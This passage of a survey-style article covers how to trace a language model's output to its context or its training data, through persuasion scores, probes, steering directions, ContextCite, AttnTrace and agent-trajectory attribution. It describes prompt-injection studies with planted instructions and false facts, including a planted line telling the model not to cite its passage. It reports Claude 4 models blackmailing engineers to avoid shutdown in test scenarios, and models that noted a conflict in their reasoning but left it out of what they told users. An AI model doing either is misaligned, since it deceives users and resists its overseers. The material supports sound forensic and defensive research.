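The sum runs over all answers a. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as they move further from the baseline p(a | q(e)). With natural logarithms, the score is in nats.

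The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how common each context is:

χ(q(e)) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q(e))

The baseline is itself an average over contexts, so it can differ from the closed-book probabilities.

Suppose a model must answer yes or no to whether someone has a fraud conviction. It sees one of ten equally common contexts: nine unrelated passages and one false accusation. With invented numbers, the scores for a famous politician and a little-known builder might be:

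| | Politician | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" with an unrelated passage | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of "yes" with the accusation | 25% | 85% |
| Baseline probability of "yes" | 7% | 13% |
| Persuasion score of the accusation | 0.16 | 1.33 |
| Susceptibility score | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The same accusation is far more persuasive about the builder. The scores measure only the size of a change, so a context that made the model more confident of the truth could also score highly.

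Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models on 122 kinds of question about real and invented entities. Contexts were almost always more persuasive when they mentioned the entity. Adding "definitely" to a context made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions. In the model they studied most closely, context changed answers significantly less for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. Context also tended to have less effect when an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). To save computing time, they measured only the first token of each answer, so they could not distinguish between answers that start with the same token.

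### How far the findings apply to harmful outputs

These experiments are most useful for finding out where the information in an output came from. They show much less about what triggered a harmful action or why the model did not refuse, because they mostly use harmless questions with short factual answers. Separate tests are needed to find out whether documents make models more likely to help with harmful requests.

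The published rates also don't give the probability that a document caused a particular answer. Jeripity Venkata set the models to choose the most probable token each time, so a rate of 85% means a model adopted the false answer on 85% of questions. On any one question, it might do so in nearly every run or almost never.

An answer that follows the document may be correct by the test's standard and still cause harm. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model answered a question about toothache from a passage full of dangerous home remedies and repeated several of them. The answer should have passed, since the task was to answer from the passage, but GPT-4o, the grader, marked it wrong because the advice was harmful.

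Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested something closer to realistic harm. They took 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, could reliably answer. They wrote documents supporting a wrong answer, then asked the models to use them in tasks such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. The user didn't seem to know the document was wrong, so a good response would at least point out the error.

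GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the claim more often than the others, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. Only these two were less likely to do the task when the stakes were higher. In a separate multiple-choice test, the models flagged the conflict in only about a third of their responses. Gemini and two open-weight models often mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

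In the realistic tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Luo and colleagues point out that users are also least likely to notice the subtler errors.

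## Can the source be read from inside the model?

Counting answers shows how often a model follows a document, but not how it produced any one answer. Anyone with the weights can also record the model's internal calculations. A hidden state is the list of numbers, usually thousands long, that a model computes for each token at each layer. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer that bring information from other tokens to the current one. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as "context" or "memory", from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state.

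With these tools, researchers can often tell whether a fairly small open-weight model took a simple fact from its context or its weights. The tools work less well on new tasks, and none can yet prove where a particular output came from.

### How a retrieval model copies an answer

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, a question-answering model trained together with its own search component. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a document. They then gave it a one-sentence document, such as "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm", and swapped the answer for another of the same type, such as Milan. Their outcome measure was:

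Y = log [ P(substitute | document) / P(true answer | document) ]

The total effect of the swap is the rise in Y when the swapped document replaces the original. To find out which parts of the model carry this effect, they used causal mediation analysis:

1. Run the model on the swapped document and save one of its hidden states.
2. Run the model on the original document, but insert the saved hidden state in place of the usual one.
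3. Measure how much Y rises compared with an ordinary run on the original document. This rise is the indirect effect of that hidden state.

Suppose the model gives Milan 1% and Stockholm 90% with the original document, so Y is −4.5. With the swapped document it gives Milan 95% and Stockholm 1%, so Y is 4.6 and the total effect is 9.1. If inserting one saved state gives Milan 30% and Stockholm 60%, Y is −0.7 and the indirect effect is 3.8. The indirect effects of different states don't have to add up to the total, because the states can interact.

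ATLAS mostly copied from the document. Nearly all of the effect passed through the hidden states of the answer tokens ("Milan"), and almost none through those of the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("capital of").

In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson left the substitute answer in place and added random noise to the model's representation of the subject or the relation. Removing the noise from either one moved the model towards the substitute answer by a similar amount. They concluded that ATLAS first uses the subject and relation to judge whether a document is relevant and, if it is, copies the answer from it.

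This judgment could be crude. When asked for the capital of Sweden after a statement that Milan became the capital of Italy, ATLAS answered "Stockholm". But after a statement only that Milan "became well-known in Sweden", it answered "Milan" with a probability of 98%.

The results were similar with documents that ATLAS had retrieved itself. However, ATLAS was trained with documents of varying quality and had to learn to handle bad ones, so ordinary chat models may judge relevance differently. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) used activation steering to extend the work to three model designs. Intervening at various places in the input could make the models copy. Making them recall a learned answer instead was harder and depended on changing the hidden states of the answer's tokens.

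### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for individual attention heads that favoured one source over the other. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. For each head, they calculated how much its output raised the score of "London" compared with "Warsaw". In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, they picked out one "memory head" that promoted the learned answer and one "in-context head" that promoted the answer given in the statement.

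They then multiplied part of the memory head's output by a negative number, which reversed its effect. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of learned answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised learned answers only to 50%. As in the ATLAS follow-up, making the model copy was easier than making it recall.

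The head mainly promoted words connected with geography. The same intervention failed on a broader set of facts, where both kinds of answer became less common and invalid answers became more common. An investigator who found this head active during a false accusation of fraud could not conclude that the accusation came from memory.

A head's role can also reverse on the same topic. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested a small Gemma model on capital cities, using either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph that supported the false answer. They switched off one head at a time and measured the change in the probability of the context's answer. These are the four heads with the largest effects in the single-sentence test:

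| Head (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| 15, 6 | +16 points | +8 points |
| 9, 3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| 13, 5 | +11 points | −13 points |

All four heads suppressed the context's answer with the single sentence, but two of them promoted it with the paragraph. Li and colleagues explain that a head's effect depends on the information it receives from earlier layers.

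For the same reason, changes to several heads can cancel out. In the paragraph test, the unaltered model gave the learned answer a probability of 3%. Changing the three most useful heads raised this to 24%, but changing the top ten raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues got better results by choosing heads that helped in every type of conflict and running the model twice, saving the heads' normal outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. This is a good way to control a model, but it doesn't show which source the unaltered model used.

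### A direction for relying on context

The choice between sources may be easier to find in the hidden states than in individual heads. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of prompts with the same false statement and the same question. One prompt told the model to ignore the context and the other told it to use only the context. Copying activations from one run to the other at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the choice of source. The answer appeared later, at around layer 24 of 32. Similarly, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the learned answer and the context's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network in all the model families they tested.

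Minder and colleagues then searched layer 16 for a single direction that represented the choice. They could set the hidden state's position along this direction with the formula:

h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, u is the direction (a vector of length 1), and u·h is the state's position along it. The formula replaces that position with a chosen value c and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. They used c = 6 to make the model follow the context and c = −6 to make it follow its memory.

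Minder and colleagues removed the instruction about which source to use and steered the model only by setting c. On 83% of questions, the model gave the context's answer at one setting and the learned answer at the other. With written instructions and no steering, the figure was 95%. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task. They found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models. Steering worked best when the model could copy the answer directly from the context.

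Being able to steer a model along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this with prompts that differed only in the stated authority of a claim's source. Models chose the context more often when the authority was higher. The researchers then swapped the naturally occurring positions along a direction between high-authority and low-authority prompts. This reproduced 30% to 68% of the authority effect in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, while control swaps reproduced almost none.

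The unedited models therefore seem to use such directions, although much of the effect remains unexplained. The directions transferred poorly between tasks. A direction learned on the task under test closed 57% of the gap between high and low authority, compared with 9% for one learned on a different task. An investigator would have to find the direction again for the kind of task involved in the incident.

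### A probe that predicts the source

In most experiments with conflicts, researchers infer the source from the answer. If the model outputs "London", they conclude that it used the document. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called AttriWiki from 20,000 Wikipedia pages to get examples with a known source and no conflict. They chose up to three names from each passage and used three prompts to test whether a model could produce each name without the passage.

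The researchers deleted the name from the passage if the model had produced it in any of these tests, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in the passage for the model to read. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called". This procedure gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their main probe mixes the hidden states from all layers, using weights α that it learns, and converts the result into a probability that the model used its memory:

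p = σ(w·h̄ + b), where h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe learns w and b from the labelled examples, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on hidden states from the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 on those from the last token of the name. The score is accuracy with both labels weighted equally, and its maximum is 1. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording was enough to predict some of the labels, but far from all of them.

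The probe also transferred to other questions without retraining. It was 92% to almost 100% accurate on reading-comprehension questions whose answers the models didn't already know, and 96% to almost 100% accurate on general questions with no document. On false statements that contradicted the models' knowledge, its score fell to between 0.77 and 0.81, though it still scored higher than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts.

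Brink and colleagues then tested the probe on questions that a model could answer from memory, paired with irrelevant passages. The probe still classified the source as memory 92% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting that a document was present. Accuracy fell to 72% when an unrelated passage contained the correct answer, and a more complex probe's accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing.

Brink and colleagues also tested questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage alone (overdetermination). The probe attributed 87% of these answers to the passage. They conclude that models prefer the context in such cases, but nobody knows the true source of these answers. In the training data, the passage contained the answer in every example labelled "context" and in none labelled "memory", so the probe may have partly learned to detect whether the passage contained the answer.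 This would also explain its lower accuracy with the unrelated passages.

Models gave more wrong answers when they seemed to use the wrong source. Errors were up to about 70% more common when a model needed its memory but the probe indicated that it had used an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when it needed the passage but seemed to use its memory. Many answers were still wrong when the source was right. The method needs a new probe for each model, and it works poorly on text that has no clear name or short answer to examine, which includes many harmful outputs.

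### When the document and memory agree

When a document and the model's memory agree, the wording of an answer doesn't show which one the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues call this problem the attribution blind spot. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, examines the model's hidden states instead. It is named after the psychological process by which people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

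The method runs the model twice, once with only the query and once with the query and the document. At each selected layer ℓ, it compares the hidden states at the last token:

s_ℓ = (h_ℓᶜ − h_ℓ⁰) · v_ℓ

Here h_ℓᶜ is the hidden state with the document and h_ℓ⁰ is the one without it. The vector v_ℓ is the direction along which the difference between these two states varies most in a sample of 100 documents. For example, if the hidden state moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (3, 4) and the score is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A simple classifier then uses the scores from 10 to 23 layers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

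Yu, Xing and colleagues tested nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each on 250 Wikipedia passages from the WikiMIA collection. They labelled older passages as seen in training and newer ones as unseen. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen seen passage than to a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their method scored 0.71 to 0.95, while the best methods based on the probability the model assigned to the passage scored only 0.55 to 0.60. Comparing the text and token probabilities from the two runs averaged only 0.58.

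Even a perfect classifier would detect only whether a model had seen a document before, not whether its output came from its weights or its context. A model can take facts from the copy in its context even if it was trained on the document, and it can recall facts that appear in a new document because it learned them elsewhere.

The method also may not detect exposure at all, because the seen and unseen passages come from different periods. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built a classifier that used only the words in each passage, without a language model. On WikiMIA it identified 94.7% of the seen passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. A similar classifier scored an AUC of 0.91 on BookMIA, a collection of book extracts on which Computational Reality Monitoring scored 0.84 to 0.97. *LLM Dataset Inference*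 (2024) also found that some tests for training data only distinguished older Wikipedia text from newer text.

The hidden states could therefore reflect a passage's date or style. Yu, Xing and colleagues matched passages by topic and varied the prompts, and the signal mostly remained, but neither check removes the difference in dates. The models they tested also date from 2024, so some of the passages labelled as unseen may have been in the models' training data.

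On a third collection, MIMIR, the method did no better than guessing (0.49 to 0.55). Yu, Xing and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's seen and unseen documents having different sources, but that should make them easier to tell apart. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) instead describes MIMIR as a random split of shuffled documents. The poor result may mean that the labels were wrong for the models tested. MIMIR's labels apply to models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, and Llama, Mistral and Qwen may have been trained on documents from both groups.

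A fairer test would use a model with public training data and a random split of similar documents. *CheckMIABench* (2026) ran this kind of test on Pythia models, and none of the existing methods it tried did significantly better than guessing. Until Computational Reality Monitoring passes a similar test, its scores are weak evidence that a model had seen a particular document.

### Investigating without access to the weights

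Most outside investigators can only send prompts to a commercial model, so they cannot record its hidden states. They could ask the developer to run these methods. A probe trained on a different model would not be a reliable substitute. Some services report token probabilities, but results on WikiMIA and in *CheckMIABench* suggest that these are weak evidence of whether a document was in the training data.

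The ATLAS experiments are easier to adapt because an investigator can edit the answer, subject and relation in a document separately. In the builder example, the investigator could change "fraud" to "tax evasion" in the forum post. If the assistant then reports tax evasion, it is copying the accusation from the post. Changing the builder's name in the post would test whether the assistant checks that the post is about the right person.

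A famous politician is a harder case, because the post and the model's memory may each be enough to produce the original accusation. Editing the accusation in the post shows only whether the post can override the model's memory, so the investigator should also ask the question without the post. To estimate the post's effect without help from memory, the investigator could use an invented politician's name in both the post and the question.

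These tests should use the exact model version involved in the incident. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When a statement contradicted what the models had learned, post-training made the instruction-following Ministral 3 models give the learned answer 21 percentage points more often on average, and made Qwen3 models give it 13 points less often. If a company has since updated its model, the new version may rely on documents more or less than the one that caused the harm.

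## How can an output be traced to a passage in the context?

In the builder example, the forum post was an obvious passage to check because it contained the accusation. But a real context may hold hundreds of passages, too many to edit by hand. Context attribution methods automatically score how much each part of the context contributed to a given output. They often find a planted or misread passage, but some miss a passage if another one contains the same information, so the output may have come from the context even when they find nothing.

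### Causing a statement and supporting it

A passage can cause a statement without supporting it. For example, if a news story says that the builder reported a fraud to the police, the assistant might misread it and answer that she committed one. An article can also support an answer that the model would have given from memory anyway.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for what caused an output contributive attribution and the search for what supports it corroborative attribution. An investigator who looked only for support would find nothing in the news-story case, since no page says that the builder committed fraud. Combining the two searches can expose a misreading. They gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced one of its answers, then asked it whether the answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones much better than giving it the whole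 context and asking whether the answer followed from that.

Asking a model to cite its sources takes much less computation, but a passage can include text that discourages the model from citing it. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in retrieved documents and asked GPT-4o to cite the passages behind the resulting wrong answers. Depending on the question set, 77% to 88% of the passages it cited were planted. When the researchers added a line to each planted passage asking the model not to cite it, the figure fell to between 37% and 55%.

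### How ContextCite works

ContextCite looks for causes by deleting random parts of the context:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the probability of the original output. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable the old one would have been.
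4. Convert this probability to log odds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 32 times.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from the list of sources kept.

The linear model has the form:

log odds of the original output ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and d is the number of sources. The fitted coefficient wᵢ is the score of source i, and b is the intercept. To explain one sentence of a longer answer, the method holds the earlier part of the answer fixed and uses only the probability of that sentence.

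Suppose the builder's assistant has five web pages and writes "She has been convicted of fraud". In this invented example, the fit gives the forum post a score of 8, the other four pages a score of 0, and an intercept of −6. With all five pages, the log odds are 2, a probability of 88%. Without the forum post, the log odds fall to −6, a probability of about 0.25%.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. This suits statements that depend on only a few sources and keeps the number of runs low. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences, because only two of the sentences mattered much. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, as a linear model requires.

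Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge the scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens when an investigator deletes the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = log p(output | full context) − log p(output | context without the top k sources)

In the builder example, deleting the post cuts the probability from 88% to 0.25%, a drop of 5.9 in natural log-probability. If another method had ranked a harmless page first, the drop from deleting that page would be about zero.

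The linear datamodeling score tests all the source scores together. It takes a fresh set of random deletions and, for each one, adds up the scores of the remaining sources. It then ranks the deletions by these totals and checks how closely that ranking matches the one given by the output's actual probabilities after the deletions. A result of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. An investigator can run the same check on a single incident by leaving a few deletions out of the fit.

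ContextCite, using 32 deletions, matched or beat the alternatives on both measures in question answering and summarising. It also ranked the planted instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 85% to 90% of cases in two much smaller tests on Phi-3-mini.

In one case recorded as a failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester's death instead of the planted text. But the model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

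### What the intercept estimates

When every source is deleted, all the v's are zero and the predicted log odds equal the intercept, b. So b estimates how likely the output would be given only the weights, the query and anything else the investigator didn't split into sources, such as a system prompt. This is ContextCite's closest measure of what the weights and query contribute. The published algorithm calculates b but returns only the scores.

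In the builder example, an intercept of −6 suggests that the model would almost never make the accusation without the web pages. For a rumour about a politician that was common in the training data, the intercept might be 2, and an article repeating the rumour might have a score close to 0.

However, the intercept b is a rough estimate. With 98 sentences, a random deletion usually leaves about 49, so the linear model has to extrapolate a long way to an empty context. Neither quality measure would reveal an error in b, because the log-probability drop doesn't use it and adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change their ranking. It is safer to run the model once more with every source deleted and measure the log odds directly.

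### Two passages that say the same thing

Leave-one-out is a simpler method that deletes one source at a time:

scoreᵢ = log p(output | full context) − log p(output | context without source i)

It fails badly when two passages say the same thing. Suppose a blog has copied the forum post's accusation, and either page is enough to make the assistant repeat it:

| Pages kept | Log odds of the accusation | Probability |
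|---|---|---|
| Post and blog | 2 | 88% |
| Post only | 2 | 88% |
| Blog only | 2 | 88% |
| Neither | −6 | 0.25% |

Deleting either page alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though together they account for almost all of the risk. This is another case of overdetermination, but here both causes are in the context.

ContextCite works better because some of its random deletions remove both pages. Whenever it keeps the post, the log odds are 2. When it deletes the post, the blog remains half the time, so the log odds average −2, halfway between 2 and −6. The post's score is the difference between 2 and −2, which is 4, and the blog's score is the same. Both pages stand out, although each score is only half the full effect of deleting both, which is 8.

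But the intercept is now wrong. In the best-fitting line it is −4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, when the true probability is 0.25%. The error becomes serious with more copies. If five pages make the same accusation, a random deletion removes all five only once in 32 times. Each page scores 0.5, and the intercept rises to 0.5, a probability of 62%. (These figures assume many random deletions and ignore LASSO's shrinking of small coefficients.) An investigator who relied on the intercept would blame the weights for an accusation that came from five web pages. Running the model once with no pages would give the true figure of 0.25%.

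### Faster methods and planted text

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each source, plus one for the full context. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made it more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts. It reuses calculations for text that comes before the deleted source. It can also score whole paragraphs first and examine sentences only in the most important ones, or use a smaller model from the same family. On one set of questions, scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.94.

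These shortcuts make leave-one-out practical for long contexts, but they aim to reproduce its scores, so they presumably reproduce its problem with duplicates too.

Attention weights offer a different shortcut. They determine how much information each attention head takes from each earlier token, and the model computes them anyway. A simple average over all the heads was nearly as accurate as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore developed AT2, which learns how far to trust each head:

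scoreᵢ = Σ_h θ_h × A_h(i)

Here A_h(i) is head h's attention to source i while the model writes the output, and θ_h is the learned coefficient for that head. Learning the coefficients took about 64,000 runs of the model, with 32 random deletions for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half as long as one run. AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite's approach with many deletions. AT2 can also trace an answer to sentences in the model's chain of thought.

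TracLLM and AttnTrace are designed to find planted text after an attack. To find five passages, TracLLM divides the context into up to ten groups, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores and splits each of those in half. It repeats the scoring, selection and splitting until each group is a single passage. It runs the search with three scoring rules (leave-one-out, each group alone, and a version of the Shapley value) and takes the highest score for each passage.

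Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, showed that when several passages lead the model towards the same output, each receives less attention. Their method draws 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer of these passages share the attention at once. It counts only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, then averages each passage's score over the samples.

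They compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the same malicious instruction appeared at five random places in documents averaging about 11,000 words. In the other, the search system retrieved 50 texts for each question from a database containing five planted texts with a false answer. Each method had to name five passages. The table gives the share of the named passages that were planted, and the average time per output:

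| Method | What it needs | Planted instructions | Planted false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of the output | 17% (192 s) | 27% (27 s) |
| Each passage alone | Probability of the output | 94% (4 s) | 77% (2 s) |
| ContextCite | Probability of the output | 72% (411 s) | 74% (170 s) |
| TracLLM | Probability of the output | 94% (404 s) | 80% (135 s) |
| AT2 | Attention weights, prior training | 87% (3 s) | 66% (2 s) |
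| AttnTrace | Attention weights | 99% (22 s) | 95% (8 s) |

Leave-one-out did worst, as expected from the duplicate example. ContextCite did much better, but it used 500 deletions here so that it would need about as much computation as TracLLM.

Testing each passage alone did surprisingly well for a method that takes so little compute, because any one copy of the planted text could produce the output. It fails when the output depends on two passages together. In the TracLLM study, Wang and colleagues planted one text containing a person's favourite phrase and another containing an instruction to output that phrase. Testing passages alone found only 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. In a similar test, AttnTrace found 98%.

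These tests count a passage as correct if the researchers planted it, whether or not it caused the output. A better check is to remove the passages a method identifies and see whether the output changes. When the context held three copies of an instruction, removing AttnTrace's top five passages cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%.

The method also worked on closed models. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs from GPT-5, and removing the passages they identified cut the success rate from 60% to zero. This probably works because a planted instruction affects many models in a similar way. But Llama's probabilities don't reflect what GPT-5 learned in training, so they can't be used to predict what GPT-5 would have written without the documents.

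### Tracing an agent's actions

An agent's context grows with every step, and much of it is text the agent wrote itself. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay this history one step at a time and measure how likely the final action becomes:

gᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

A large gain gᵢ means the action became much more likely once the model had read step i. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed delivery and the agent immediately issues a refund. The method traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings. In another, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The step with the highest score was the user's report that an expensive laptop had unexpectedly saved money and brought in extra income.

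Qian and colleagues then score each sentence in the most important steps by adding two numbers. The first measures how much less likely the action becomes when the sentence is removed. The second compares the action's likelihood given only that sentence with its likelihood given the history up to that point. The second number helps when a sentence is repeated, because removing one copy may change nothing even if that copy alone is enough to make the action likely.

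Replaying the steps in order treats duplicates differently from leave-one-out. If two search results make the same false claim, the earlier one gets most of the credit and the later one almost none. This helps find where a claim first entered the record. But an agent's note that it has decided to issue a refund will also make the refund much more likely, so the investigator still has to find what led to the note. Qian and colleagues built eight test cases, too few to show how often the method would find the right step in real incidents.

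Larger tests appeared later in 2026. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, a benchmark from August, marks one primary component and an ordered chain of steps for each action. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, object that one action can have several sources, depending on what is being asked about it. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, for example, the decision to cancel may come from the company's policy and the reservation number from the customer's first message.

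The A3Bench benchmark contains 1,396 audit questions about simulated customer service and other agent tasks. Each question is about which policy an action followed, where a value such as a reservation number came from, how an error spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour. Each has one correct source, along with any steps that carried its information to the action.

Liu and colleagues' system uses three small open-weight models to rank the steps. Each model compares the action taken with an alternative that leaves out the detail being investigated, then measures how sensitive this comparison is to each part of the record, giving more weight to text related to the question. If all three models rank the same step first, the system chooses it. Otherwise, another small model chooses from their top-ranked steps.

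On 1,041 questions held back for testing, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best frontier model in the comparison, scored 60.4% after reading the whole record. Newer models may overtake the system, since the other frontier models tested were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers used the newer GPT-5.6 to help write the answer key. ContextCite and leave-one-out ranked the correct source first only 32% to 45% of the time, partly because they score an action as a whole and can't take the audit question into account.

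Even a perfect score on A3Bench wouldn't establish what caused an action inside the model. Liu and colleagues say they trace the visible record, and that their results don't identify causes in the model's internal computation or establish responsibility. The answer key records where the basis for an action first appears in the history. If an agent cancelled a booking because of a habit learned in training, and a policy in its context also required the cancellation, the answer key could still list the policy as the correct answer.

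### When no passage is found

One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' randomly chosen examples shows how hard it is to interpret low scores. Llama-3-8B read a Wikipedia article and correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest score for any sentence was 0.04, meaning that keeping the sentence raised the odds of the answer by only about 4%. Scores this low could mean either that the model already knew the answer or that the article mentioned his party so often that a random half of it was still enough.

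A passage can also influence a statement through an earlier part of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the first sentence to a document that gives the year of birth, but it may find no source for the second, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence. The same can happen when an agent acts on its own notes.

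Sometimes the cause is in a part of the context that the method didn't score. If an investigator splits only the web pages into sources, the scores won't show the effect of the operator's line about controversies. The method may also miss a hostile tone that builds up over many sentences, because LASSO can set each sentence's small effect to zero.

Deletions can also create misleading scores. Suppose a document says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so it changes who visits San Francisco as well as removing where Charlie lives.

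When no passage scores highly, the investigator should delete all the retrieved material at once. If the output becomes very unlikely, the material mattered even though no single passage stood out, and restoring it in groups can narrow down the source. If the output remains likely, the weights and the rest of the context were enough to produce it. The retrieved material may have been enough too, so this result doesn't show which the model used.

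The investigator should also generate new answers and count how many contain the accusation. ContextCite and leave-one-out measure only the probability of the original wording, so a deletion may appear to remove the accusation when the model would still make it in different words.

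## How can an output be traced to training?

If an output is still likely after an investigator deletes all the retrieved material, the next step is to find which part of training made it likely. Comparing models on the same context can often narrow this down to one stage of training. Tracing a behaviour to individual training examples is harder. It has worked for planted data and for failures to refuse, but for many everyday habits, removing the suspected examples made no more difference than removing random ones.

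### Same context, different model

The simplest test is to keep the context the same and change only the model. Developers train models in stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point during training.

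| Models compared | What a difference shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and finished model | Post-training changed the behaviour | Which stage changed it |
| Checkpoints before and after one stage | That stage changed the behaviour | Which examples were responsible |
| Two developers' models | The context alone doesn't explain the behaviour | Which of many differences in training mattered |

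The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and checkpoints of its OLMo models, so outsiders can compare a model at different stages of training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI company Goodfire, compares OLMo 2 before and after preference training. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction about format, such as a word limit. The model complied with the harmful requests much more often after preference training. Without the format instruction, both checkpoints refused. Preference training had therefore introduced the weakness, and the format instruction triggered it.

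Comparisons with a base model can mislead, because a base model often doesn't act as an assistant. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared an early OLMo 3 model with a version they had fine-tuned. The early model gave a usable answer 14.5% of the time, and the fine-tuned one 49%. When they started the early model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its behaviour moved closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some habits the difference disappeared. A low rate of some behaviour in a base model may therefore mean only that the model wasn't answering the question.

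Developers can also change one part of training and see how the model's behaviour changes. In fictional test scenarios in 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations: safety training had encouraged this by mistake, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap and the model had fallen back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining.

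They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tools, while the tests gave the model tools. When they trained a base model on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Alignment also kept improving during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that its rewards had caused the problem. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as we would expect if it was drawing on stories about AIs in general.

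This is good but indirect evidence. Better training data can reduce a behaviour regardless of what caused it, and most of the experiments gave existing models extra training instead of repeating Claude 4's training with the gap filled.

### Searching the training data for the same words

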